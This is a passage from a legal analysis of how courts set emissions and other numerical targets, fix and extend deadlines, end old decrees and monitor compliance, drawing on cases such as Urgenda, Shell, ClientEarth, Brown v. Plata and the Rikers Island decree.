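In 2013, the Dutch environmental foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens sued their government, asking the court to order a percentage cut in emissions rather than a specific plan. In June 2015, the District Court of The Hague ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. An appeals court upheld the order in 2018, as did the Dutch Supreme Court on 20 December 2019. The higher courts based the duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

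The Convention contains no emissions target, so the courts had to derive one. They began with the aim, which governments had accepted, of keeping warming below 2°C. A 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, put the corresponding cuts for developed countries as a group at 25% to 40% by 2020. International climate conferences had repeatedly referred to that range. The Dutch government had planned a 30% cut until 2011, when it lowered its goal to a European target of 20% without giving a scientific reason why a smaller cut would be enough. The courts chose 25%, the bottom of the range, and left any decision to go further to the politicians.

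The state objected that the range applied to developed countries together and not to the Netherlands alone. The Supreme Court replied that the state had not shown why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the group. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because every country could make a similar argument. Hurwitz, by contrast, had counted foreign emissions against the *Juliana* plaintiffs.

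Dutch courts cannot order parliament to pass a law with particular contents. The Supreme Court saw no conflict between that rule and the order, since the government could choose how to comply, for example by closing power stations, taxing fuel or insulating houses. Nobody had to approve a plan, and checking compliance only required comparing two official statistics. This largely meets Hurwitz's concern about judging whether a government has done enough. The policy judgement was in the choice of 25%, which Dutch critics could fairly call a major political decision by the courts.

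Emissions in 2019 were about 18% below the 1990 level. The government closed the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam at the end of that year instead of in 2024, and a state research agency forecast a cut of about 23% for 2020, with a range of 19% to 26%. Then the pandemic reduced traffic and industrial activity, and the winter was mild. Official statisticians first put the 2020 cut at 24.5%, just short of the target, and later revised it to about 25.5%. In 2021 emissions rose again, to about 24% below 1990. The order set a target only for 2020, so the rebound did not clearly breach it.

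The state therefore formally complied, but the order was probably only part of the reason. Judging by the forecast, the Netherlands would more likely than not have missed the target without the pandemic. A target for a single year is easy to check, but the weather or a recession can determine whether the defendant meets it.

A newer Dutch order leaves even the size of the emissions cuts to the government. Early in 2026, Greenpeace won a case that partly concerned protecting people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The district court gave the state 18 months to set binding emissions targets for the whole economy. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend that duty while the state appeals, except for aviation and shipping, which Greenpeace had not asked the court to cover. If the state publishes targets, a judge may have to decide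 whether they are strict enough to satisfy the Paris climate agreement, which would bring back the difficulty Hurwitz described.

### South Africa's test of reasonableness

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to housing and health care. It requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve these rights progressively. The Constitutional Court has used the word "reasonable" to review social policy without setting targets of its own.

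Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people who ended up on a sports field near Cape Town after an eviction crew bulldozed and burned their shacks. In *Grootboom* (2000), the court said it would ask whether the housing programme was reasonable, not whether the government could have spent its money better. To be reasonable, the programme had to be coherent, properly funded and open to the people in greatest need. It failed because it was building permanent houses for the future but had nothing for people with no shelter now. The judges refused to define a minimum that everybody could claim immediately, because they lacked the information to do so.

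In the Grootboom housing case, South Africa's Constitutional Court issued a declaration with no deadline and left monitoring to the country's Human Rights Commission. Irene Grootboom still had no permanent house when she died in 2008.

The claimants did better in *Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). The drug nevirapine could reduce the risk that a mother would pass HIV to her baby at birth, and its manufacturer had offered it to the government free for five years. But the government confined it to two research sites in each province, so most doctors in public hospitals could not use it for this purpose. The Constitutional Court found the restriction unreasonable and ordered the government to lift it without delay. The government also had to take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling, but it could change the programme if a better method appeared. The Constitutional Court removed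 a lower court's requirement that the government report back, because it saw no sign that the government would disobey.

The results probably differed in large part because lifting a restriction on a free drug is simpler than housing people. The Treatment Action Campaign was also an organised movement that could keep up the pressure. The reasonableness standard works well for identifying a group that a policy has left out, but it is much less useful for deciding when the government has finished, because it sets no numerical target.

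### *Shell*: a duty without a number

A private company can object that a court is making a rule for it alone that the legislature has made for nobody, although it cannot object that the court is taking over a branch of government. This issue recurs throughout the case that the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie brought against Shell with support from six other organisations and over 17,000 citizens, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

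In May 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. Most of those emissions come from customers who burn Shell's products. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own operations and make a serious effort to achieve it for its customers' emissions. The court relied on the general duty of care in Dutch law and took the percentage from scientific scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, in which global emissions fall by about 45%. As in *Urgenda*, the court let the defendant choose how to make the cuts.

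The appeals court set the order aside in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but could not determine a precise percentage (Insurance Journal, 2026). A court cannot work out one company's required cut from a global average. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, the emissions attributed to Shell would rise even though global emissions fell. The judges also doubted that limiting Shell's sales would help, because other traders could supply the same fuel. They saw no threatened breach in Shell's own operations, because the company already planned a large enough cut there.

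Shell calls that ruling a complete rejection of the claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) says that Shell already has a duty to cut emissions. Both are right, because the duty appears in the court's reasoning but the court ordered nothing.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). The court will review whether the appeals judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, and it will not consider new facts. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast an opinion from the Advocate General, the court's independent legal adviser, in late 2026 or early 2027, and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. News outlets had reported neither by the end of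 November 2026.

Courts elsewhere face the same question about customers' emissions. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas, as described by Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

### When a court will set a figure

Judges rarely invent the numerical targets they impose. The French climate order used a target from the Energy Code, and judges in Britain and France have enforced air pollution limits from European law. In *Urgenda*, the judges went further by turning a scientific range for emissions cuts into a legal duty, but the Dutch government had already endorsed that range and had once planned to exceed its lower end. The prison population limit in *Brown v. Plata* lay between the 130% of design capacity that the claimants' evidence supported and the 145%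 that a state panel had considered workable.

The number also has to fit the defendant. The 350 parts per million in *Juliana* described the atmosphere and the 45% in *Shell* described the world, so a judge would still have to work out one defendant's share. The *Urgenda* judges had a similar but smaller problem, because their number covered a group of countries and the defendant was one member. They resolved it by making the state explain why it should do less. The appeals court in *Shell* did not put a similar burden on the company.

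It helps if the judge can choose a minimum. The Dutch courts chose 25%, the bottom of a range of 25% to 40%, which let them say that anything less was unlawful without claiming to know the best policy. A court will also want to know that meeting the figure would do some good, which is harder to show if a competitor can sell what the defendant does not.

A suitable numerical target may still not be enough to win an order. US federal courts apply stricter rules on standing than Dutch courts do, and the *Juliana* majority might have refused to order even a precise target. The Dutch government's own abandoned 30% plan was among the facts that helped Urgenda most, because it made it hard to argue that 25% was impossible, a difficulty that a defendant avoids if it never publishes a figure.

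## How deadlines and end dates are set, moved and lifted

Much as they do with targets, judges usually take a deadline from a statute, the defendant's own plan, evidence of what is feasible, or an agreement between the parties.

A statutory date is the easiest to defend, but it has usually passed by the time anyone sues. European law required the United Kingdom to bring nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from traffic, below a set limit by 1 January 2010. The judges dealing with the breach needed a new date, and in 2015 they adopted the one the government had proposed. A defendant can hardly call its own timetable impossible, but it has a reason to overestimate the time it needs when a judge may adopt its estimate.

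Evidence can show that a proposed deadline allows more time than necessary. Later in the same dispute, the government maintained that five cities could not realistically have clean air zones, which restrict or charge polluting vehicles, before 2020. But two of those cities, Birmingham and Nottingham, were already aiming for 2018 and 2019.

The parties to a consent decree negotiate its dates, which lets the defendant raise practical problems before it is bound. The defendant may still fail to comply, as the Los Angeles transport authority did when it missed the crowding limits it had agreed to.

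### Why an order must be specific

Rule 65(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge issuing any injunction to give reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. The judge must include that description in the order itself and can't just refer to the complaint or another document.

The rule that an order must state what it requires protects defendants from being punished for guessing wrong. In the 1960s a Philadelphia judge ordered a dockworkers' union to "comply with and to abide by" an arbitrator's decision about working practices. The union's lawyer asked what that required and got no clear answer. After a strike, the judge held the union in contempt and fined it $100,000 a day. The Supreme Court threw out the order and the fine in 1967 because the order didn't tell the union what it had to do.

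An injunction to "obey the Clean Air Act" would generally fail for the same reason. A numerical limit avoids the problem.

### Deadlines for a plan, a step or an outcome

A court can set a deadline for producing a plan, taking a particular step, or achieving an outcome. Plan deadlines are the least intrusive. They are also the easiest to meet, because a defendant can publish a bad plan on time. Outcome deadlines come closest to what the claimants want, but whether the defendant meets one may depend on luck, as with the Dutch emissions target, and the court may not learn of a failure until the deadline arrives.

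Deadlines for steps are easy to check, but a defendant can take the step while the original problem continues. That happened in a case about Forest Haven, the District of Columbia's institution for people with developmental disabilities. *Evans v. Fenty* (Huvelle, 2010) recounts the history. Residents sued over their care in 1976, and the District agreed to a consent decree in 1978. In 1990, after holding the District in contempt, the court ordered it to move the remaining 233 residents elsewhere by 30 September 1991. By October they had all left and the institution had closed.

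The 1991 deadline had worked for the part of the problem it covered, but the residents still did not get the care they were owed. In 1995 the court held the District in contempt again because it was paying care providers late, employed too few case managers and offered inadequate homes and day programmes.

### ClientEarth and the British air pollution plans

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, sued the British government in July 2011 over nitrogen dioxide pollution. The government admitted that it was breaking the European limit, which countries had to meet by 2010. European law also required countries that missed that deadline to produce a plan that would keep the period of excess pollution "as short as possible". Under its plans, the government expected some areas to exceed the limit until 2025.

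The UK Supreme Court first issued only a declaration, in May 2013. By July 2014 the forecasts were worse, and the government expected three areas, including London, to be over the limit even after 2030.

In April 2015 the Supreme Court added an order requiring the government to produce new plans. Writing for all five judges in *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, Lord Carnwath (2015) explained that courts often accept a formal promise instead of an order when a public body admits its breach and is willing to put it right. The government's lawyer could not give one because of election restrictions on government business. Carnwath also wanted to make clear to the next government, whichever party formed it, that it had to act immediately. ClientEarth had asked for new plans within three months, but the court gave the government until 31 December 2015, in line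 with the government's own timetable.

The order gave both sides "liberty to apply", which is permission to return to court in the same case instead of starting a new one. Either side could ask the court to change the timetable or to settle legal questions that came up while the government was preparing the plans.

The government published its second plan on 17 December 2015, two weeks early. In November 2016 the High Court held the plan unlawful. The government had aimed for compliance by 2020, and by 2025 in London, largely because its officials routinely ran their pollution forecasts at five-year intervals. One official had also told ministers that the European Union would probably not move to fines before 2020. The judge, Neil Garnham, held that the government had to aim for the soonest possible date and choose the route that cut exposure fastest. Its measures also had to make compliance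 likely, not just possible, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge quashes DEFRA air quality plan over non-compliance* (2016).

Garnham ordered a draft of the third plan by 24 April 2017 and the final version by 31 July. The government wanted more time, but he thought the work was urgent enough to justify a shorter public consultation than usual, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *When the court should look over the shoulder of a decision-maker* (2016).

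Elections then disrupted the timetable again. On 13 April 2017 the government asked to delay the draft until 9 May because of local elections. Five days later the Prime Minister called a general election, and the government asked to move the deadlines to 30 June for the draft and 15 September for the final plan. This second request reached the court on 24 April, the day the draft was due.

The government relied on "purdah", the convention that ministers and officials avoid controversial announcements before an election. Garnham (2017), in *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, accepted that a consultation might distract voters and would be harder for officials to publicise, but thought these effects modest. Because purdah was a convention, it could not override a court order. He gave most weight to public health. The government itself had estimated that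 nitrogen dioxide's effect on mortality was equivalent to 23,500 deaths a year, or more than 64 a day. He also rejected the suggestion that officials could make up the lost time later, because they should already have been working as fast as possible.

The judge allowed the government to delay the draft until 9 May, because newly elected councillors would need to respond to it, but refused the rest of the request. The deadline for the final plan stayed the same. The government published the draft on 5 May and the final plan on 26 July, five days early.

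In *ClientEarth No.3 v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, Garnham (2018) held in February 2018 that this third plan was also unlawful because its measures for 45 local authority areas were insufficient. Those areas were over the limit, but the government expected them to comply by 2021, and the plan did not require their authorities to do anything more. The government asked for ten months to write a supplement. He gave it until 5 October, a little over seven months, because neither earlier order had allowed as long as ten.

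Garnham also made it easier for ClientEarth to return to court. In 2016 he had refused to let it challenge the final plan without making a fresh claim, which needs a judge's permission. This time he let it challenge the supplement without a fresh claim, but called this wholly exceptional. He did not doubt the government's good faith, but wrote that the history showed that "good faith, hard work and sincere promises are not enough". The court could not realistically monitor the government itself, so he relied on ClientEarth, which had the expertise and had brought only arguable claims. He did not give ClientEarth the same right against the Welsh ministers, who were facing their first such case and had conceded early that their plan was deficient.

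The government met the deadlines for its second and third plans, but both plans were inadequate. Each time, ClientEarth had to wait for publication, sue and win before the government had to improve the plan. It won almost 11 months after the second plan was published and about seven months after the third. Requiring a draft did not prevent this delay, because Garnham rejected ClientEarth's challenge to the 2017 draft, brought under its liberty to apply, and the successful challenge came after the final version. In 2015, five years after the legal deadline for meeting the annual limit, 37 of the country's 43 air quality zones were still over it. The orders probably sped up the planning, but a deadline alone does not ensure that a plan is adequate.

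### *Brown v. Plata*: an outcome with a moving date

California's prisons were built for just under 80,000 people and at one point held about twice that number. Prisoners had proved that medical and mental health care was unconstitutionally poor, and earlier orders to improve it had failed. Three federal judges concluded that crowding was the main cause. They gave the state two years to cut the prison population to no more than 137.5% of design capacity, or roughly 110,000 people.

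At trial the state did not argue that it needed more time. It later submitted a five-year plan, which the judges rejected. When the Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four in May 2011, Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that the state could still ask for five years. He wanted any extension to come with conditions to prevent needless delay.

The lower court then divided the two years into stages. The population had to fall to 167% of capacity by 27 December 2011, to 155% and 147% at six-month intervals, and to 137.5% by 27 June 2013. The intermediate targets let the judges find out early if the state was falling behind.

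California fell behind schedule, and in January 2013 the judges moved the final date to the end of that year. The state meanwhile asked them to lift the limit on its prison population, arguing that prison health care had improved enough, and they refused. The judges then granted several short extensions while the two sides negotiated. In February 2014 they gave California until 28 February 2016.

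In return for this last extension, the state agreed not to appeal against the order and not to send more prisoners to other states. The judges also set two new intermediate targets and appointed an official who could order the release of prisoners if the state missed one.

California's prison population fell below the 137.5% limit early in 2015, about a year before the final deadline and more than a year and a half after the original one. The court order contributed to the drop, and so did Proposition 47, which voters approved in November 2014 and which reduced the penalties for some theft and drug offences. Even then, the judges kept control of the population limit until they could be satisfied that compliance would last, and a receiver continued to run prison medical care.

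The extensions kept prisoners in crowded conditions for longer, but they never changed the number, and the longest one added a sanction that the original order lacked.

### Suspended declarations of invalidity

When a court finds a statute unconstitutional, the statute normally stops having effect at once. Courts in Canada and South Africa can delay that result with a suspended declaration of invalidity, which gives the legislature time to write a replacement. The declaration doesn't require anyone to act, so a legislature that does nothing is not in contempt, but its statute lapses when the suspension ends.

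In 1985, the Supreme Court of Canada held that almost all the laws Manitoba had enacted since 1890 were invalid because they were only in English, and the constitution required French as well. To avoid the chaos of leaving the province with hardly any legislation, the court kept the laws in force for as long as translation and re-enactment required. The parties then agreed to finish the main statutes and regulations by the end of 1988 and the rest by the end of 1990.

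Courts later often suspended rulings against statutes whose loss would have been far less drastic. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban on doctors helping patients to die, and gave Parliament 12 months to respond. An election interrupted Parliament's work, and the new government asked for six more months. The judges called an extension even more problematic than the original suspension, because it keeps people subject to a law already found unconstitutional. They allowed four months, about the length of the interruption, and let individual patients apply to a judge for an exemption in the meantime. The extension ran out on 6 June 2016 and the new law took effect on 17 June, so for 11 days there was neither the old ban nor a federal replacement.

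A Quebec court was more generous when it struck down part of the new law in September 2019. It suspended its ruling for six months to give Parliament time to respond, then extended the suspension four times, partly because of the pandemic. Parliament passed the replacement 18 months after the ruling. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held that suspensions should be rare and that the government must justify the length of any it requests.

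South Africa's constitution expressly allows courts to suspend a declaration that a law is invalid, for any period and on any conditions. In *Fourie* (2005), the Constitutional Court found that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was unconstitutional and gave Parliament until 1 December 2006 to fix the law. If Parliament missed the deadline, the words "or spouse" would automatically become part of the Marriage Act, and same-sex couples could marry under it. Justice Kate O'Regan would have made the change immediately. Parliament's own law took effect one day before the deadline.

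The default in *Fourie* meant that the couples would win even if Parliament did nothing. The Constitutional Court can extend a suspension before it expires, but in 2006 it held that it could not revive one afterwards, because by then the law had lapsed.

### Changing or ending an American order

A US federal judge can modify or end an injunction under Rule 60(b)(5) if the defendant has satisfied the order, if a court has overturned an earlier judgment on which the order was based, or if continuing to apply the order is "no longer equitable". Most disputes about structural injunctions concern the third ground. For decades the test for this ground was strict. In 1932 the Supreme Court required a "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions" before it would change an order against a group of meatpacking companies.

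*Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991) made school desegregation orders easier to end. Oklahoma City had bused pupils to integrate its schools since 1972. In 1984 the school board returned younger children to neighbourhood schools, which left 11 of 64 elementary schools more than 90% Black. The appeals court applied the 1932 test and kept the order in force. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three, holding that desegregation orders were never meant to last forever. A judge should end one if the board had complied in good faith for a reasonable time and had removed the remaining effects of past discrimination "to the extent practicable". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that an order should stay in force while racially separate schools were likely to return and there were still feasible ways to prevent it.

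The following year, *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) dealt with changing an order without ending it. Boston officials had agreed in a consent decree to build a jail with one prisoner in each cell. The number of prisoners grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The Supreme Court held that a defendant must first show a significant change in facts or law, and that the proposed modification must then be suited to that change. Defendants ordinarily can't rely on events that they expected when they signed, and a judge should not rewrite a decree merely to bring it down to the constitutional minimum.

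*Horne v. Flores* (2009) went further. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had won a ruling in 2000 that the state was spending too little on teaching English to pupils who didn't speak it well, and years of orders and fines followed. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on that funding and should have asked whether Arizona now satisfied the federal statute by other means, such as better teaching methods or school management. Once a state has achieved an order's purpose and has a "durable remedy" in place, keeping the order in force is improper.

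Justice Samuel Alito gave three reasons for flexibility in these cases: they last long enough for circumstances to change, they involve federal judges in state and local government, and officials sometimes don't resist the orders against them. For example, an education department may welcome a decree that forces the legislature to give it more money. Justice Stephen Breyer feared that defendants would now be able to reopen settled cases endlessly.

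Jason Parkin, a law professor, shares Breyer's worry. In *Aging Injunctions and the Legacy of Institutional Reform Litigation*, he argues that *Horne* encourages officials to delay reforms in the hope of an early exit, and that repeated motions use up the claimants' limited legal resources. But the later rulings he cites are mixed, with five granting such motions and six refusing them. One of the five ended part of the Texas Medicaid decree that the Supreme Court had upheld in *Frew*. These rulings are only examples, and a full count would be hard to make because many decrees sit in court archives that are hard to search.

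### The two-year rule for prisons, and expiry clauses

The Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to curb court orders against prisons, lets a defendant ask a judge to terminate an order two years after it was made, and again one year after each refusal. The order doesn't expire by itself, but once the defendant asks, the judge must end it unless he or she finds in writing that it is still necessary to correct a "current and ongoing" violation, goes no further than necessary and is the least intrusive way to correct the violation.

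The statute also pushes judges to rule quickly by automatically suspending an order 30 days after a request to end it if the judge hasn't ruled. The judge can postpone the suspension by up to 60 days for good cause. Prisoners need fresh evidence for each request, and they may struggle to produce it if the prison has improved only because of the order.

An order's drafters can avoid some of this uncertainty by including an end clause. Parkin distinguishes clauses based on time from clauses based on performance, and notes that some orders combine them. If a fixed date arrives before the violation has ended, the claimants have to sue again. Parkin prefers performance clauses, especially for things that are easy to measure, such as an agency's delays or error rates, but concedes that a benchmark chosen 20 years ago may no longer reflect what the law requires.

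Other orders go unenforced as lawyers retire, judges die and officials forget. Parkin warns against assuming that an inactive order has ended. He cites the 1997 *Flores* consent decree, which sets minimum standards for children in immigration custody. The decree saw little activity for years until lawyers used it in 2007 to challenge conditions at a detention centre in Texas, and again in 2015 on behalf of children who had fled violence in Central America.

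### Old decrees and new governments

Members of Congress also took up the complaint, made by state attorneys general in *Frew*, that a consent decree binds an official's successors. Bills introduced in the House of Representatives from 2005 onward, none of which became law, would have let state and local officials seek to end a decree after four years, or once the official who agreed to it had left office. The claimants would then have had to prove that the decree was still needed.

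The *Shakman* case in Illinois led to a decree with no end date. Michael Shakman, a candidate for election, sued in 1969 over patronage, the practice of giving government jobs to people who worked for the ruling party. He argued that it forced public employees to support that party's candidates. In 1972 the governor's office and others agreed to a decree that forbade them to let political considerations affect the jobs of existing employees. Almost half a century later, the office of Governor J.B. Pritzker asked to be released from it.

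The judge refused in March 2021. Chang (2021) explained in *Shakman, et al v. Cook Co Democratic, et al* that officials cannot bind their successors by consent alone, and that a decree must rest on a continuing rule of law. This one rested on the First Amendment, which protects most public employees from punishment for their politics. The claimants also had recent evidence. Investigators had found that the state's transport department hired people as "staff assistants", a category supposedly exempt from the rules on political hiring, and gave them ordinary work. Some then moved into protected jobs. A special master who examined the years 2009 to 2014 concluded that the governor's office had "played a key role". The state had since written a new employment plan but had not yet carried out significant parts of it.

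In August 2022 the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision and ended the decree for the governor's office. It found that the state had done enough to establish a durable remedy and that responsibility for state hiring should return to officials who answer to the voters.

The staff assistant scandal supports both sides. It happened about 40 years into the decree, which suggests either that patronage would have been worse without supervision or that supervision had stopped preventing it. The appeals court's trust in voters is also questionable, because the original complaint was that patronage distorted elections. Still, the state could point to new hiring procedures, not just the passage of time. The District of Columbia had a weaker case when it asked to leave the Forest Haven decree. It argued that a 1982 Supreme Court ruling had lowered the constitutional standard, but it had waited 27 years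 to say so and had agreed to further orders in the meantime. It had also created a new agency and hired more staff, but Huvelle considered this insufficient without lasting improvements in the residents' care. In 2010 she refused to end the case, which closed in 2017 after the District had met the requirements.

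## How courts check compliance

A judge needs to know what is happening inside the institution to enforce a deadline or decide whether an order has achieved its purpose. The table lists the main ways courts find out, from the lightest oversight to the heaviest. It shows the usual arrangements, but a particular order may differ.

| Tool | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
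| Defendant's own reports | Nobody; the order requires them | Defendant | Complete, but the defendant chooses what to disclose | Regular reports, often sworn |
| Claimant's right to return | Nobody; the order grants it | Claimant at first, sometimes the losing side later | Published information and whatever the court makes the defendant hand over | A request for a ruling |
| Monitor | Judge, often from names the parties agree on | Usually the defendant | Sites, records and staff | Compliance reports |
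| Special master | Judge | The defendant, or both sides in shares | Evidence from both sides | Findings, recommendations and sometimes orders |
| Expert panel | Judge, often from the parties' nominees | Usually the defendant | Whatever its technical question requires | Expert assessments |
| Receiver | Judge | Defendant | The same as a manager's | Management decisions |

### Reports and the right to return

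A defendant's own reports are cheap and draw on the best knowledge of the institution, but the defendant decides what to count. The *Flores* decree limits how long the US government may hold migrant children, currently to 20 days in family detention centres. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is responsible for those centres, reported the average stay only for children it had already released, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s treatment of migrant kids prompts judge to appoint watchdogs* (2026). An average like that can be accurate but still mislead, because it leaves out children whose long detention has not ended. The claimants' side testified that ICE had held 1,560 children for more than 20 days within a six-month period, according to Scripps News' *Judge appoints independent monitors to examine for-profit ICE lockup*. In August 2026 Judge Dolly Gee appointed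 a special master and a monitor, and called "absurd" the government's position that somebody else should pay for them.

A court can give claimants the right to return to court if the defendant fails to comply, as ClientEarth did over the British government's air pollution plans. This requires little work from the court, but it depends on claimants who have money and expertise, and they often learn of a failure only after it has happened.

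An order can let plaintiffs object before a government misses a deadline. In Connecticut, a 1992 order allowed lawyers for neglected children to object if the state's child welfare department was "likely" to break its consent decree. The following year the legislature cut more than $8.7 million from the department's budget request, and the lawyers objected a year before the deadline for reducing social workers' caseloads. The judge took hiring numbers from the department's budget request and set dates for them, starting with 145 social workers by 1 July 1993 and another 145 six months later. An appeals court upheld the dates. In *Juan F. v. Weicker*, Pratt (1994) reasoned that they added no new duty because they only ensured that the department would meet a deadline it had already accepted.

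### The monitor on Rikers Island

New York City's jails, most of them on Rikers Island, have had the same monitor since 2015. Prisoners sued in 2011 over violence by officers, and the city settled with a decree of 63 pages and 318 provisions. CityLand, a New York Law School publication, described the arrangement in 2016. The parties agreed on Steve Martin, a corrections consultant and former officer, as monitor. The city pays for him and his staff, who have free access to the department. He can approve or reject the commissioner's policies for many of the decree's requirements. The city can end the supervision by complying substantially with the decree for 24 months.

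The same article warned that so much detail might keep the city under supervision for decades. For example, the decree provides for retraining camera operators who don't properly film a prisoner's removal from a cell. Supervision may yet last that long, but the violence that led to the lawsuit has been a far bigger obstacle to ending it than the filming rules.

Martin's first report, in 2016, rated no provision as non-compliant, and he thought people should be "cautiously optimistic". Many of those ratings meant little because the deadlines hadn't arrived. The Legal Aid Society, which represents the prisoners, says he has since filed more than 50 reports on the lack of progress.

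Those reports gave Judge Laura Taylor Swain grounds for four further remedial orders and, in November 2024, for holding the city in contempt of 18 provisions. A monitor can tell a judge what is wrong but can't make the institution fix it. A monitor also has some reason to be lenient with the body that pays the fees, and some reason to keep finding problems, since the job ends when the problems do. A judge can reduce the risk of leniency by controlling the fees, but the incentive to keep finding problems is harder to remove.

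### A special master in Los Angeles

The titles "monitor" and "special master" overlap. Pratt called the Connecticut monitor a special master "by another name" because he held hearings and made findings of fact that the judge had to accept unless they were clearly wrong. Some special masters mainly write reports. The Center on Juvenile and Criminal Justice lists 27 that one of them filed on California's youth prisons between 2006 and 2013. Other special masters decide disputes, subject to the judge's review.

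Donald Bliss had that second kind of job in the Los Angeles bus case. The 1996 decree measured crowding by the load factor, the number of passengers divided by the number of seats. A bus with 40 seats and 48 passengers has a load factor of 1.2. After the 1997 limit of 1.35, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) had to bring each line down to 1.25 by 30 June 2000 and 1.2 by 30 June 2002, but it could choose how. A working group drawn equally from both sides dealt with disputes first, and Bliss resolved those it couldn't settle.

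When the first deadline passed, the two sides disagreed about how to measure crowding. The MTA wanted to average crowding across all its lines. Bliss read the decree as requiring each line to stay within the limit during any 20-minute peak period, and on that basis the working group found almost every line in breach.

Bliss then had to choose a remedy. The MTA proposed buying 130 buses on top of 53 it had already planned, and said it could also manage its fleet better. The riders asked for 553, arguing that if better management could solve the problem, the MTA would have tried it already. Bliss thought the right number was between the two. After a revision in May 1999, he settled on 248 buses, plus spares, to meet the overdue 1997 target, with more to follow for the next target.

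The trial judge upheld the requirement for 248 buses in September 1999 but told Bliss to reconsider the rest using newer data. The MTA had to have leased buses running by 3 January 2000, for use until the new ones arrived. It appealed instead and had the order suspended, and the second target date passed while the appeal was pending.

The MTA argued that Bliss could only mediate. In *Labor/Community Strategy Center v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority*, Silverman (2001) upheld the order, replying that the decree sent disputes to Bliss "for resolution". The MTA had itself claimed broad powers for Bliss when it wanted him to stop the riders from organising a fare strike. Silverman also rejected the objection that a federal court was taking over a local agency's decisions, because the MTA had agreed to this way of settling disputes, had broken the decree before Bliss ordered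 anything, and had been free to propose its own adequate plan.

Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall dissented, arguing that the MTA had consented to the targets but not to this remedy, and that buying buses without the usual state and federal approvals could cost it funding on which it relied heavily. The only evidence was that those approvals took about six months, twice as long as the order allowed. Her point about time is good, and a longer deadline or an exception for late approvals would have met it. Her argument about consent is weaker because the decree required the MTA to take money from other programmes if it missed a target.

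Bliss's orders did not end the crowding. In the summer of 2003, 57 lines were still above the 1997 limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Labor/Community Strategy Center v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority*. Bliss issued another large order in 2004 and resigned in February 2006. The judge did not replace him, because the decree was due to expire that October.

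The riders asked the court to extend the decree. They calculated that as few as 9% of lines met the final target in 2005 and 2006, while the MTA claimed between 94% and 99% compliance from the same data. "In some sense, both figures are correct," wrote Silverman (2009) in *Labor/Community v. L.A. County Metro*. Under the decree's test, a single reading over the limit made a line non-compliant for the whole quarter, whereas the MTA counted the share of 20-minute periods without an overcrowded reading. The trial judge found substantial compliance and let the decree expire, and the appeals court agreed. Berzon dissented in *Labor/Community Strategy Center v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority*, writing that the MTA had not complied "substantially or otherwise". The drafters had defined precisely how to identify a violation, but not how many violations would be too many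 for the decree to expire.

### An expert panel for South Africa's social grants

The *Black Sash* case of 2017 arose after South Africa's Constitutional Court had stopped supervising the agency that paid social grants. The South African Social Security Agency paid about 17 million grants, mostly for children and older people, through a private company, Cash Paymaster Services. In 2013 the court found that the agency had awarded the contract unlawfully, but it left the contract in force so that people would still get their money. The agency later told the court that it would make the payments itself from April 2017, so the court ended its supervision in November 2015.

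By April 2016 officials knew they would not be ready, but they didn't tell the court. Weeks before the contract expired, the agency still had no lawful way to pay anybody once it ended. Black Sash, a human rights organisation, applied urgently to the Constitutional Court. On 17 March 2017 the judges ordered the agency and the company to continue the payments for another 12 months on the same terms.

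This time the court also required reports from people outside the agency. The agency and the minister for social development, Bathabile Dlamini, had to report on oath every three months. The court also arranged for a panel of independent lawyers and technical experts, chosen after the parties suggested names, to work with the Auditor-General, the state's official auditor. The panel assessed the agency's progress and also reported to the court every three months.

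A panel suits a problem like this because judges can't easily tell whether a payment system for millions of people will work. But a panel can only advise, and the agency still missed its deadline. In March 2018 the court let Cash Paymaster Services handle cash payments for six more months while the post office took over. The judges now had independent assessments, though, and could plan a handover.

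The court also considered whether Dlamini should personally pay some of the legal costs. She had set up teams that reported directly to her, bypassing the agency's managers, and had not told the court about them. A retired judge held an inquiry into her part in the crisis. In September 2018 the Constitutional Court ordered her to personally pay 20% of the costs of Black Sash and another organisation, and asked prosecutors to consider whether she had lied under oath. A criminal court convicted her of perjury in 2022.

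### Receivers and the Rikers manager

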